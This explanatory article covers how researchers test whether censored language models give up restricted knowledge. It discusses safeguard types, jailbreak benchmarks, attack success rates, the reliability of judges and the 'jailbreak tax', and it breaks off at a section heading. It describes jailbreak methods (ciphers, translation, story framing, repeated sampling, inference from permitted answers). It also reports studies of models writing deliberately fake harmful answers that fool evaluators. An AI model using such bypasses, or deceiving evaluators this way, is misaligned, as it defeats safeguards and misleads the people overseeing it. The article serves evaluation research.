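# Testing whether censored language models give up restricted knowledge

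## What is a censored language model?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to write text itself. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A censored language model is one that its developer has made to withhold some knowledge from its users. This can mean either that the model's replies leave out the restricted knowledge or that nobody can learn it by using the model. A tester can check a single reply by sending a request and noting whether the forbidden content is there. Whether somebody can learn the restricted knowledge also depends on the user, who may already know part of the answer and may ask fifty questions instead of one.

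*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines censorship as a method a provider uses to regulate a model's inputs or outputs according to constraints the provider chooses. A constraint can concern meaning (no instructions for illegal acts) or form (no word from a given list of slurs). The paper describes the mechanism as a function f. If a text x is in the set of permitted texts P, then f(x) = x and the text passes unchanged; if not, f replaces it with a permitted text, such as a statement that the model cannot answer. The term also covers restrictions that developers build in earlier, by changing the model's internals or its training text. The definition applies to restrictions on any subject, whether or not they are justified, so a model can be "censored" by a safety rule against explaining nerve agents or a political rule against discussing a banned party.

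### The kettle maker's archive

For example, a developer has trained a model on a large amount of text, including the confidential archive of Varley & Sons, a fictional kettle manufacturer. The developer has told the model to withhold the facts in the archive, which are the restricted knowledge. One of these facts is that the company built its second factory in the town of Ostby. The region has only three other towns, Carrow, Pellin and Thorne.

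In the simplest case, a user asks for the town and the model replies that it cannot discuss the archive. This is a refusal, an answer that openly declines the request. The user still has a one in four chance of guessing the town correctly.

The model may also give a wrong answer, in this case by naming Carrow. A tester who only counts refusals will record this as a breach, but the user has learned nothing true and, if she trusts the answer, is worse off than before.

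In the remaining case, the model refuses to name the town, but the user works it out from other answers. She asks about the company's old newspaper advertisements, which are not secret, and the model describes one that shows barges loading at the second factory's canal wharf. She then asks which towns in the region lie on a canal, and the model answers that only Ostby does. Both answers were permissible, but together they identify the town as surely as the archive would. This is inference-based extraction. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from a jailbreak, which is an input designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. On this distinction, a jailbreaker wants the forbidden output itself, whereas the inferring user only needs to learn the answer.

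### Four ways to withhold knowledge

How much a user can still get out of a model depends a good deal on where the developer has put the restriction. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) divides safeguards into those that alter the model and those that a provider adds around it. Filters are added around the model, while refusal training, unlearning and the removal of training material all alter the model itself, though at different stages and to very different depths.

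*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal training as the primary safeguard against misuse. A model first learns from text in bulk. The developer then trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, often using people's or another model's judgements of its replies, until it recognises harmful requests and declines them. This further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned, but does not seem to remove much from them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier conclusion by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay intact, and that a little more training on a related task revives them. In the archive case, Ostby is still in the weights, but the model has learned when not to name it.

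Li and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale with one biology question and one cybersecurity question, worded so that the model Yi-34B refused them. They then ran an automated search for an input that would get past the refusal, and it succeeded in fewer than 50 steps. Two questions are weak evidence of how often refusals fail, but the result shows that the model already contained the answers it had refused to give.

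A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads what the user sends or what the main model writes and blocks whatever it classes as restricted. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers described permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language, had a model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without them.

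The classifier that read the answer never saw the question, so attackers got the model to word its answers so that they looked innocent on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tried a classifier that reads the question and answer together. Attackers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older system, and they found 2 in 226,000 against the new one. Two is a very small number for a comparison, and the two systems guarded different versions of Claude, although the researchers doubt that this difference mattered much. A later version that needs much less computation flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, while the earlier classifiers had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

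A filter does not change what the model behind it knows. The scoring in these experiments depends on this, because an attack succeeds on a question when the reply meets at least half as many points of a marking scheme as the reply of a model without safeguards. A filter also protects only as long as the provider runs the model. Once a developer has published the weights, anybody can run the model without the filter.

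Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The method of Li and colleagues uses two bodies of text, one on the dangerous subject and one of ordinary encyclopaedia articles. On the dangerous text, training pushes the model's internal activity away from the pattern of an expert in the subject and towards that of a novice. On the ordinary text, it holds the activity close to what it was. The quantity that training minimises is

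L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where the first term measures the distance from the novice's pattern, the second measures the drift on ordinary text, and α sets how strongly the developer wants to protect everything else.

They tried this on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy on four-option questions about dangerous biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. On a broad test of general knowledge, it fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, that average includes steep drops in virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the dangerous ones.

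If unlearning works as intended, the knowledge is no longer in the model. It may not work that well, since O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo the existing techniques for making models resist tampering. Even a perfect deletion of the Varley & Sons archive would not cover the newspaper advertisement and the canal, which were never in it.

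The remaining method is to remove documents on the restricted subject from the training text before training the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their software searched every document for terms from a list drawn from biology papers. The strict version removed all documents with two or more such terms, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version passed some of them to a classifier for a further check. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, or about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood.

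After such filtering, the model lacks the knowledge, but the documents that the developer discarded still contain it. When the researchers supplied the missing information along with the question, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. A model that was never trained on the Varley archive cannot recite it, but it can interpret a page that a user pastes in. It may also have learned about the advertisement and the canal, in which case the user can use those facts to work out the town, even though the model never contained the answer.

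### How developers check the safeguards

Developers look for weaknesses by red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. To test the first Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for success. Over an estimated 3,000 or more hours, participants extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

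Exercises of this kind are laborious, and their results are hard to compare between companies, so researchers have published fixed sets of forbidden requests, called jailbreak benchmarks. AdvBench, from 2023, contains 520 short harmful requests, and many later studies have reused it to test refusal (Young and Moody, 2026, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*). HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, combines 510 harmful behaviours with a standard procedure for attacking a model and scoring its output. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides 100 forbidden behaviours, explicit rules for what the attacker may do, scoring functions and a public leaderboard.

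The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which a judge (a rule, a model or a person) counts the attack as successful. The judge scores the reply to the forbidden request, so in the archive example it would score the refusal to name the town but not the conversation about barges.

A refusal is also hard to interpret unless the tester knows what the model could have answered. A helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, can show this. Sharma and colleagues used one for a different purpose, to write harmful examples for training their classifiers, which it could do well because it answers such requests freely. In a test of withheld knowledge, its answers show the most that the public version could be withholding. If the helpful-only version of the Varley model also names Carrow, the public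 version's refusals were hiding nothing, and a tester who credited the safeguard would be mistaking the model's ignorance for the safeguard's effect.

A public test of weapon-making knowledge would teach people the knowledge it was meant to protect. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a widely used way around this problem. Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants write four-option questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668.

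The questions are a proxy because they ask for knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous itself. Some concern a precursor that a person would have to understand first. Others concern a neighbouring topic, or one component of something that needs several. This knowledge is more dangerous than general textbook biology but far less dangerous than a working recipe for a pathogen. Subject experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the authors removed it. In biology and chemistry, two more experts checked each question for the same problem. A correct answer therefore suggests that a model may know more dangerous things, without itself giving anyone the means to make a weapon.

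Such a sign is only useful if models that have one kind of knowledge tend to have the other. Li and colleagues partly checked this using 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on these questions before and after unlearning, and each time the accuracy was similar to that on the public biology questions. This is fair support for the biology part of WMDP, but the withheld set contained nothing on chemistry or cybersecurity, where the link rests on the experts' judgement. In Li and colleagues' view, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much, while a model with a high score may have all the necessary knowledge but be unable to work out how to make a weapon from it.

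## What does a jailbreak success rate measure?

WMDP tests what a model knows, whereas an attack success rate (ASR) depends on the model's safeguards and on several choices the tester makes.

Suppose a test contains n forbidden requests. The tester sends each request to the model up to K times, usually after a jailbreak has changed its wording. Call the i-th request q_i and the model's reply on attempt t y_it. The judge J gives each reply a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define the usual rate in this way:

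ASR = (1/n) × the number of requests q_i for which J(q_i, y_it) = 1 on at least one attempt t ≤ K.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that get at least one passing reply. If a tester puts 50 questions about the Varley & Sons archive to a model, 20 times each, and the judge passes just one reply to each of ten questions, the ASR is 20%, even though 990 of the 1,000 replies failed. The rate depends on the judge, the number of attempts, and the model's generation settings.

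### Repeated attempts

A model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

For the same model and attack, with p = 0.01, this comes to 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 400.

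The formula holds for a single request, and some requests succeed more easily than others. Take ten requests, one of which succeeds on a tenth of all attempts while the other nine never do. The average chance per attempt is again 0.01, but the ASR after 90 attempts is only 10%, because nine of the requests cannot succeed however often the attacker tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore assume that the success probabilities vary across requests in a pattern that statisticians call a Beta distribution. From this they derive that, for a large number of attempts N,

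ASR@N ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α).

Here ASR@N is the rate with N attempts per request, and C and α depend on how the probabilities vary. When many requests almost never succeed, α is small and the rate climbs slowly.

So the ranking of two attacks can depend on how many attempts each gets. Feng and colleagues found that an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that makes simple changes to a request's text did worse than another attack, ADV-LLM, on the first attempt, but better once each had 15 attempts. Their formula can also forecast the results of a longer attack. Using data from 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Such a forecast applies only to the requests, attack, model and judge used to produce the data.

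*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a request as a success only if all k attempts succeed, so the rate falls as k grows. An attack that works nine times in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but it has a 35% chance of succeeding all ten times. The strict rule measures how reliable an attack is, while the usual one suits a developer who wants to know whether a persistent attacker will ever get through.

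The usual rule assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, but she probably can't if she is looking for a fact she doesn't know. Suppose the Varley model names one of the region's four towns at random each time somebody asks about the second factory. In 20 attempts, it has a 99.7% chance of naming Ostby, the correct answer, at least once, and a judge who can check the archive would record a successful extraction. By then the attacker will probably have seen all four names, and she still won't know which one is correct.

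### The model's settings

The most important setting here is the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely next word. Replies to the same request are nearly identical at a temperature of zero and vary more at higher temperatures.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested how such settings affect the ASR. They put 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, under 49 combinations of settings, and drew 49 replies to each request under each combination. When they counted one reply per request, the ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 replies succeeded, the ASR rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests succeeded less often, while others went from practically never succeeding to succeeding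 occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for a single reply, but not over 49 replies. This is because the chance of at least one success in K replies, 1 − (1 − p)^K, rises steeply as p, the chance that a single reply succeeds, moves away from zero.

Published comparisons between attacks have not always given each attack the same number of attempts. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older method, GCG. They generated 392 replies to each request under various settings for their own method and had a program choose the best, but generated only one reply to each request for GCG. With 392 attempts, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue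 that we can't tell from these two figures.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker can succeed by repetition alone. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 attempts per request, against a baseline of sending each unaltered request once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests to Llama 2 fifty times each, at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88%, and most of the others had stayed below 60% on Llama 2. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a good part of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage over the baseline may have come from repeated attempts.

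### What the judge counts

The simplest judge is keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, such as "I'm sorry". This takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but it also counts incoherent, empty or off-topic replies as successes.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared several automatic judges with people. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 replies, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (least jailbroken) to 1 (fully jailbroken). Keyword matching scored the replies 0.484 higher than the labellers did, on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks tended to run opposite to theirs (a correlation of −0.394). One of the attacks, which translates requests into Scots Gaelic, had a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4. When Souly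 and colleagues repeated its inventors' published example, they got three replies that began in much the same way and contained nothing useful.

Their own judge, StrongREJECT, is a language model with a marking scheme. It decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the reply is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8.

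Any refusal scores 0. For other replies, the score is the sum of the two ratings, minus 2, divided by 8, which gives a number between 0 and 1. In the archive example, suppose the model states that the second factory stood on Station Road in Carrow and opened in 1911. A judge might rate this 5 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, which gives (5 + 4 − 2)/8 = 0.875. Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a successful jailbreak, so this reply would count as one.

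The answer is false, since the factory was in Ostby, but neither rating measures whether a reply is true. The judge is instructed to mention errors in its written comments, and a capable model may mark down a claim it recognizes as wrong. Souly and colleagues made errors easier to recognize by choosing requests that anybody with internet access could answer well within an hour. A judge that has never seen the Varley archive could not recognize this error and would give the answers "Carrow" and "Ostby" the same score.

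On the labelled replies, StrongREJECT had an average error of 0.077, compared with 0.580 for keyword matching, and almost no bias towards high or low scores. This is good evidence that it can tell a useful-looking answer from an evasive one. Whether an answer obtained through a jailbreak is also correct is a separate question, which researchers have studied as the "jailbreak tax".

### One set of attacks, three judges

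Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge can matter. They ran eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) using the same 50 requests from AdvBench, for 150 attempts per attack. The three judges were keyword matching, a classifier that other researchers had trained on people's preferences between replies, and the language model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions.

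The results differed most for an attack that translates each request into four less common languages, translates the replies back into English and keeps the best one. Keyword matching counted 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the StrongREJECT-style judge 4 (2.7%). Of the eight attacks, it ranked first under two judges and last under the third. When the researchers read Vicuna's replies, they found that 31 out of 50 merely translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase but does not answer the request.

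The StrongREJECT-style judge counted more successes than the classifier for some attacks, so it is not consistently the strictest. An attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story scored 0 out of 150 with the classifier and 56 with the StrongREJECT-style judge. Attacks that use persuasion scored 10 and 79. These gaps may come from different definitions of success or from mistakes. The researchers could not tell which because they had no independent labels for the individual replies.

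The ranking also changed when the researchers altered the number and arrangement of attempts. On Vicuna, the story attack scored 32% with one reply per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When they allowed the story attack five replies and cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds, the story attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack lost starting points as well as attempts, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of those two changes.

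In another experiment, they used no jailbreak and sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times in its original wording. They set the temperature to 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. In the main experiment, where the model gave one reply to each unaltered request, none of the three judges counted a success. With 100 replies per request, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT-style judge. One of the researchers read the replies and estimated the true figure at about 42%, based on his own impression of what counted as a success.

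Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make a harmful reply improbable without ruling it out. If so, a test that sends each request only once could miss harmful replies that the model can still give. Some of the rise could also come from the judges, since every extra reply gives a judge another chance to be wrong. With 50 replies per request, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed replies would count about 39.5% of requests as successes even if every reply had failed. The reading by hand makes it unlikely that judging errors explain the whole rise, but it is a single informal estimate.

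The study has other limits. All three models are small, and two date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. Qwen3-30B also helped to write or guide some of the attacks that it later judged. The researchers ran the full experiment only once and do not claim statistical significance. Still, the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is too wide to be due to chance, and much of it comes from replies that merely translated the request.

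### What should the rate estimate?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such problems begin before anyone chooses a judge. They compare an ASR to the survival rate in a medical trial. If 65% of patients in a trial are alive after three years, doctors use that figure mainly to estimate survival for future patients. To compare two treatments, they need survival rates over the same period, not two years for one treatment and three for the other. An ASR likewise estimates an underlying probability of success, but testers often fail to define which one.

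In their view, a definition needs three parts: a criterion for success, a description of the requests that matter, and the conditions under which the attacker works. For the Varley archive, a tester might say that an attack succeeds if the user can afterwards name the right town, that the relevant requests are questions about any fact in the archive, and that the attacker may ask 20 questions but cannot see the weights. Keyword matching would be a poor judge under this definition because it doesn't test what the user has learned. Another tester might care only whether the model names a town at all, in which case a judge that recognises place names would be enough. A third could measure success by how much the user's belief in the right answer rises, which is roughly what impermissible information leakage (IIL) measures.

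Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, and that researchers increasingly question this. Their own evidence concerns requests that are not harmful. Among the 160 supposedly forbidden requests that Chu and colleagues used, some ask for tips on adult dating apps or how the subscriptions of adult websites work. A model that answers them does not break the rules under any reasonable reading, yet each answer raises its attack success rate. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of over 80% in this category as a failure of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

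Refusal can also mislead in the other direction, because a model that declines to name the second factory's town but answers the questions about barges and canals would get full marks.

Even with a good definition, the judge's errors affect the estimate. Let a be the true share of successes, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge passes, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly passes. With one reply per request, the expected result is

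ASR = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems for which a is 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time. On one system, the judge counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes, so the reported ASR is 60%. On the other, it counts 76% and 16%, so the reported ASR is 46%. The first system looks less safe, although attackers do equally well against both. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Two of their judges often mistook a harmless type of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

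### How accurate are the judges?

Researchers have since built more elaborate judges and tested them against human labels. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the stories, code and disclaimers that jailbreaks leave in a reply mislead judges. Their system, also called JailMeter, therefore cuts a reply down before judging it. One language model splits the reply into pieces, and another picks the pieces that relate to the forbidden question. Two more rate the selection for relevance and conciseness, and the system revises the selection until these ratings stop improving. A final model then decides whether the remaining text gives a complete answer.

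To test this, they put 60 harmful questions to GPT-4o mini using 11 jailbreaks and discarded open refusals, which most judges recognise easily. They labelled 330 of the remaining replies as successes or failures. A reply counted as a success only if it showed that the model had understood the request and answered it completely and clearly. JailMeter's verdicts matched the labels in 97.27% of cases, StrongREJECT's in 80.89%, and those of JailbreakRadar, a judge from an earlier comparison of attacks, in 29.09%.

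Only 73 of the 330 replies were successes, so a judge that always answered "failure" would be right 77.9% of the time. One of the older methods in the comparison got that score without finding a single success. StrongREJECT's 80.89% is therefore poor, since it missed about three quarters of the successes. JailbreakRadar found nearly all of them, but it also counted most of the failures as successes.

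Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on the same two sets of replies, one of 330 and one of 400. The larger set, JailbreakQR, includes refusals, and three people had labelled each of its replies. Five of the judges rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five, a version of Qwen that does not refuse to read harmful text. JADES, which breaks a forbidden question into weighted parts and marks the reply on each part, did best. It agreed with the labels on 92.3% of the 400 replies and 95.2% of the 330. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and 93.0%, and the HarmBench classifier reached 88.3% on the larger set.

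StrongREJECT scored 80.89% in one study and 93.0% in the other on the same 330 replies. The most likely reason is the choice of judge model, which was GPT-4o mini for Huang and colleagues, although the two studies also ran their judges at different temperatures. A study that says only that it used StrongREJECT therefore omits important details. JailMeter also lost its lead when Mu found JADES more accurate on both sets, including the one JailMeter's developers had compiled.

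Each set of replies comes from a team that was also proposing a judge and may have built the same idea of success into its labels and its judge. The two sets also use different definitions of success. Mu counted partial successes in the set of 400 as successes, while a reply in the set of 330 had to give a complete answer to be labeled a success. The answer did not have to be true, so a judge could match every label without detecting false answers.

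Automatic judges may be least reliable on the most dangerous subjects. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a set of three judges against human labels for 600 jailbreak attempts on subjects such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The judges agreed with the human labels in 89.0% of cases, but in biology they missed 33% of the replies that people had labelled as real jailbreaks, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. The human labellers were experienced in attacking models but had no expert knowledge of the subjects, so they too could have accepted plausible but wrong answers.

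### Where the rate is useful

The ASR can still be useful when the harm is in the text itself. If a model writes a threatening letter to a minority group, the letter is harmful whether or not anything in it is true, so a judge can assess the harm by reading it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the output alone may be enough for harassment, whereas help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and practical. Testers still have to define success, because people disagree about what counts as hate speech or stereotyping, but they don't have to find out what anybody has learned.

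Measuring the ASR is also a cheap way to find broken safeguards. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their requests and score the replies in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar, so a developer can afford to repeat such a test after every change to a model. The exact percentage hardly matters here, because one clear success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize the use of ASRs to compare systems or attacks, but they expressly exempt red-teaming that looks for failures.

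Developers can also use the ASR to compare two versions of a model, provided they keep the requests, attempts, settings and judge the same and check that the judge is equally accurate on both versions. If the ASR then rises from 5% to 40% after an update, the safeguards have probably become weaker. When the restricted knowledge is a fact or a skill, the tester still needs to check whether the replies counted in that 40% are correct.

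## Are answers obtained past a refusal correct?

A tester who holds the Varley archive can look up whether the second factory was in Ostby. But forbidden questions about explosives or pathogens usually have no answer key, so an expert has to mark the replies. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, point out that using a language model as the judge is circular, because nobody knows whether it has the expertise either. A bad answer is also as hard to interpret as a refusal, because the jailbreak may have confused the model, or the model may never have known a better answer.

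Some false answers are hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) concluded that hallucinations account for many apparent jailbreaks. Other false answers are deliberate. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested more than 80 models by giving them harmful requests and the choice to refuse, comply or write a fake answer that only looks harmful. Many models often chose the fake, while others, such as GPT-5, almost never did. Because the researchers spelled out the options, these rates are weak evidence of how often models write fakes unprompted.

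Researchers then told the models to write fake answers and gave them to eight established judges. More capable models generally wrote more convincing fakes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fooled all eight judges. One fake from another model explained how to make two chemicals that do not exist. A simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity did much better than the judges, flagging over 99% of the fakes from three open models and under 5% of their ordinary answers. Outside testers can't use this method on a commercial chatbot because they can't see its internal activity.

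Testers can also check a reply against published sources. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a system that splits a reply into steps, searches the web for evidence on each step and checks that the steps are in a workable order. They tested it on 154 fake replies from the dishonesty experiments. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of these as successful jailbreaks, and the new system still counted 42.2%.

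Wu and colleagues also rechecked samples of replies that four public benchmarks had recorded as successes. Their system rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of each sample from three benchmarks, and none of the 77 replies from the fourth. No expert settled these disagreements, so the figures measure how often the system disagreed with the original labels, not how often the labels were wrong. The method also relies on web content, which makes it less suitable for checking knowledge that people have tried to keep off the web.

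### Harmless questions with known answers

Nikolić and colleagues avoided the problem by using harmless questions with known answers, so they could mark every response. They made models refuse these questions, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. They also had each model from before it learned to refuse, so they knew how well it could have done.

Their questions included 1,000 on biology from WMDP, 1,000 school mathematics problems and a set of harder competition problems. They used Llama 3.1, an open model, in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. To make it refuse, they either gave it a standing instruction not to discuss the subject or, for the two smaller versions, fine-tuned it on examples of refusals. The instruction made the 70-billion-weight version refuse 99.6% of the school problems.

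For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing safety training. They reworded the school problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking but kept the same numbers and answers, and the model refused 92.8% of them. Because the odd wording could itself have made the problems harder, they also wrote a version about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

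The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

jailbreak tax = (A_base − A_jail) / A_base.

Here A_base is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and A_jail is its accuracy after the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama originally got 79.2% of the biology questions right. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy to 60%, the tax is (79.2 − 60)/79.2, or about 24%.

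The tax leaves out the questions that the model still refuses. If a jailbreak gets answers to only 20 of 100 biology questions, but the model answers those 20 as accurately as ever, the tax is zero and the attacker gets about 16 correct answers. The maximum tax depends on the type of question. A model that guesses among four options still gets 25% right, so even a jailbreak that wiped out all of Llama's biology knowledge would show a tax of only about 68%. The tax can go higher on mathematics problems without options, where guessing rarely gives the right answer.

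Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks on five benchmarks. Two reversed the artificial safeguard, with a contrary instruction or with further training. The other six were published jailbreaks, which used methods such as filling the prompt with examples of compliance, translating the question, or having a second language model rewrite the text around it. The share of accuracy lost ranged from almost nothing to 92%. PAIR, a jailbreak that uses a second model, reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%.

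The contrary instruction restored the model's full accuracy, so the knowledge was still there and the other attacks had caused the loss of accuracy. In one example, a model had to compare the earnings of two workers after several pay rises. It correctly answered 20 kilograms of cargo in the harmless version. After a jailbreak, it answered the drug-trafficking version in full but assigned some of the rises wrongly and got 7.

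How often an attack got past the refusal did not consistently predict how much accuracy the model lost. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, while accuracy losses across the attacks reached 26%. A bypassed refusal therefore does not prove that the attacker has recovered what the model knows. Two jailbreaks can have the same attack success rate even if one preserves nearly all of the model's ability and the other preserves very little.

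Earlier evidence was mixed. Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks best at getting safeguarded models to answer tended to worsen the answers of a model without safeguards. *AgentHarm* (2024), which tests models on tasks that use software tools, found almost no loss in performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on harmful tasks under a jailbreak and 82% on harmless ones. That comparison used only one jailbreak, and the results of Nikolić and colleagues suggest that a different one could have lowered the score much more.

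They also expected that larger models might be less affected by the distortions of a jailbreak, but jailbreaking reduced accuracy about as much for the largest Llama as for the smaller ones.

### More capable models lose less

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found otherwise with newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside testers who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards, and 19 of the 28 hide the request in a cipher.

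The researchers compared each model's accuracy on harmless science questions asked plainly with its accuracy on the same questions put through a jailbreak. They did not train the models to refuse anything, so the drop in accuracy measures how much the jailbreak harms the answers, whether or not it would get past a real safeguard.

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before answering. The table shows the accuracy on each of the five tests and the relative loss, calculated from the two figures before it.

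| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6 (max), plain | Opus 4.6 (max), jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |
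| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |

Most of the average loss for Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning test. There, the model lost a larger share of its accuracy at maximum thinking effort (24.5%) than in its ordinary setting (17.3%), but it gave more correct answers under attack (73.2% compared with 62.7%). The loss grew because accuracy on plain questions rose faster than accuracy under attack. A developer who looked only at the loss could mistake this for an improvement in safety, although an attacker would get more correct answers from the model.

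The stronger models did better partly because they could read the ciphers. In a sample of transcripts from three models, decoding the question successfully correlated closely with answering it correctly, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy much less for every model stronger than Haiku 4.5. The strongest attack in the study evaded Anthropic's deployed filter almost every time, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only about 2% of its accuracy under it.

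### The best of ten ways of asking

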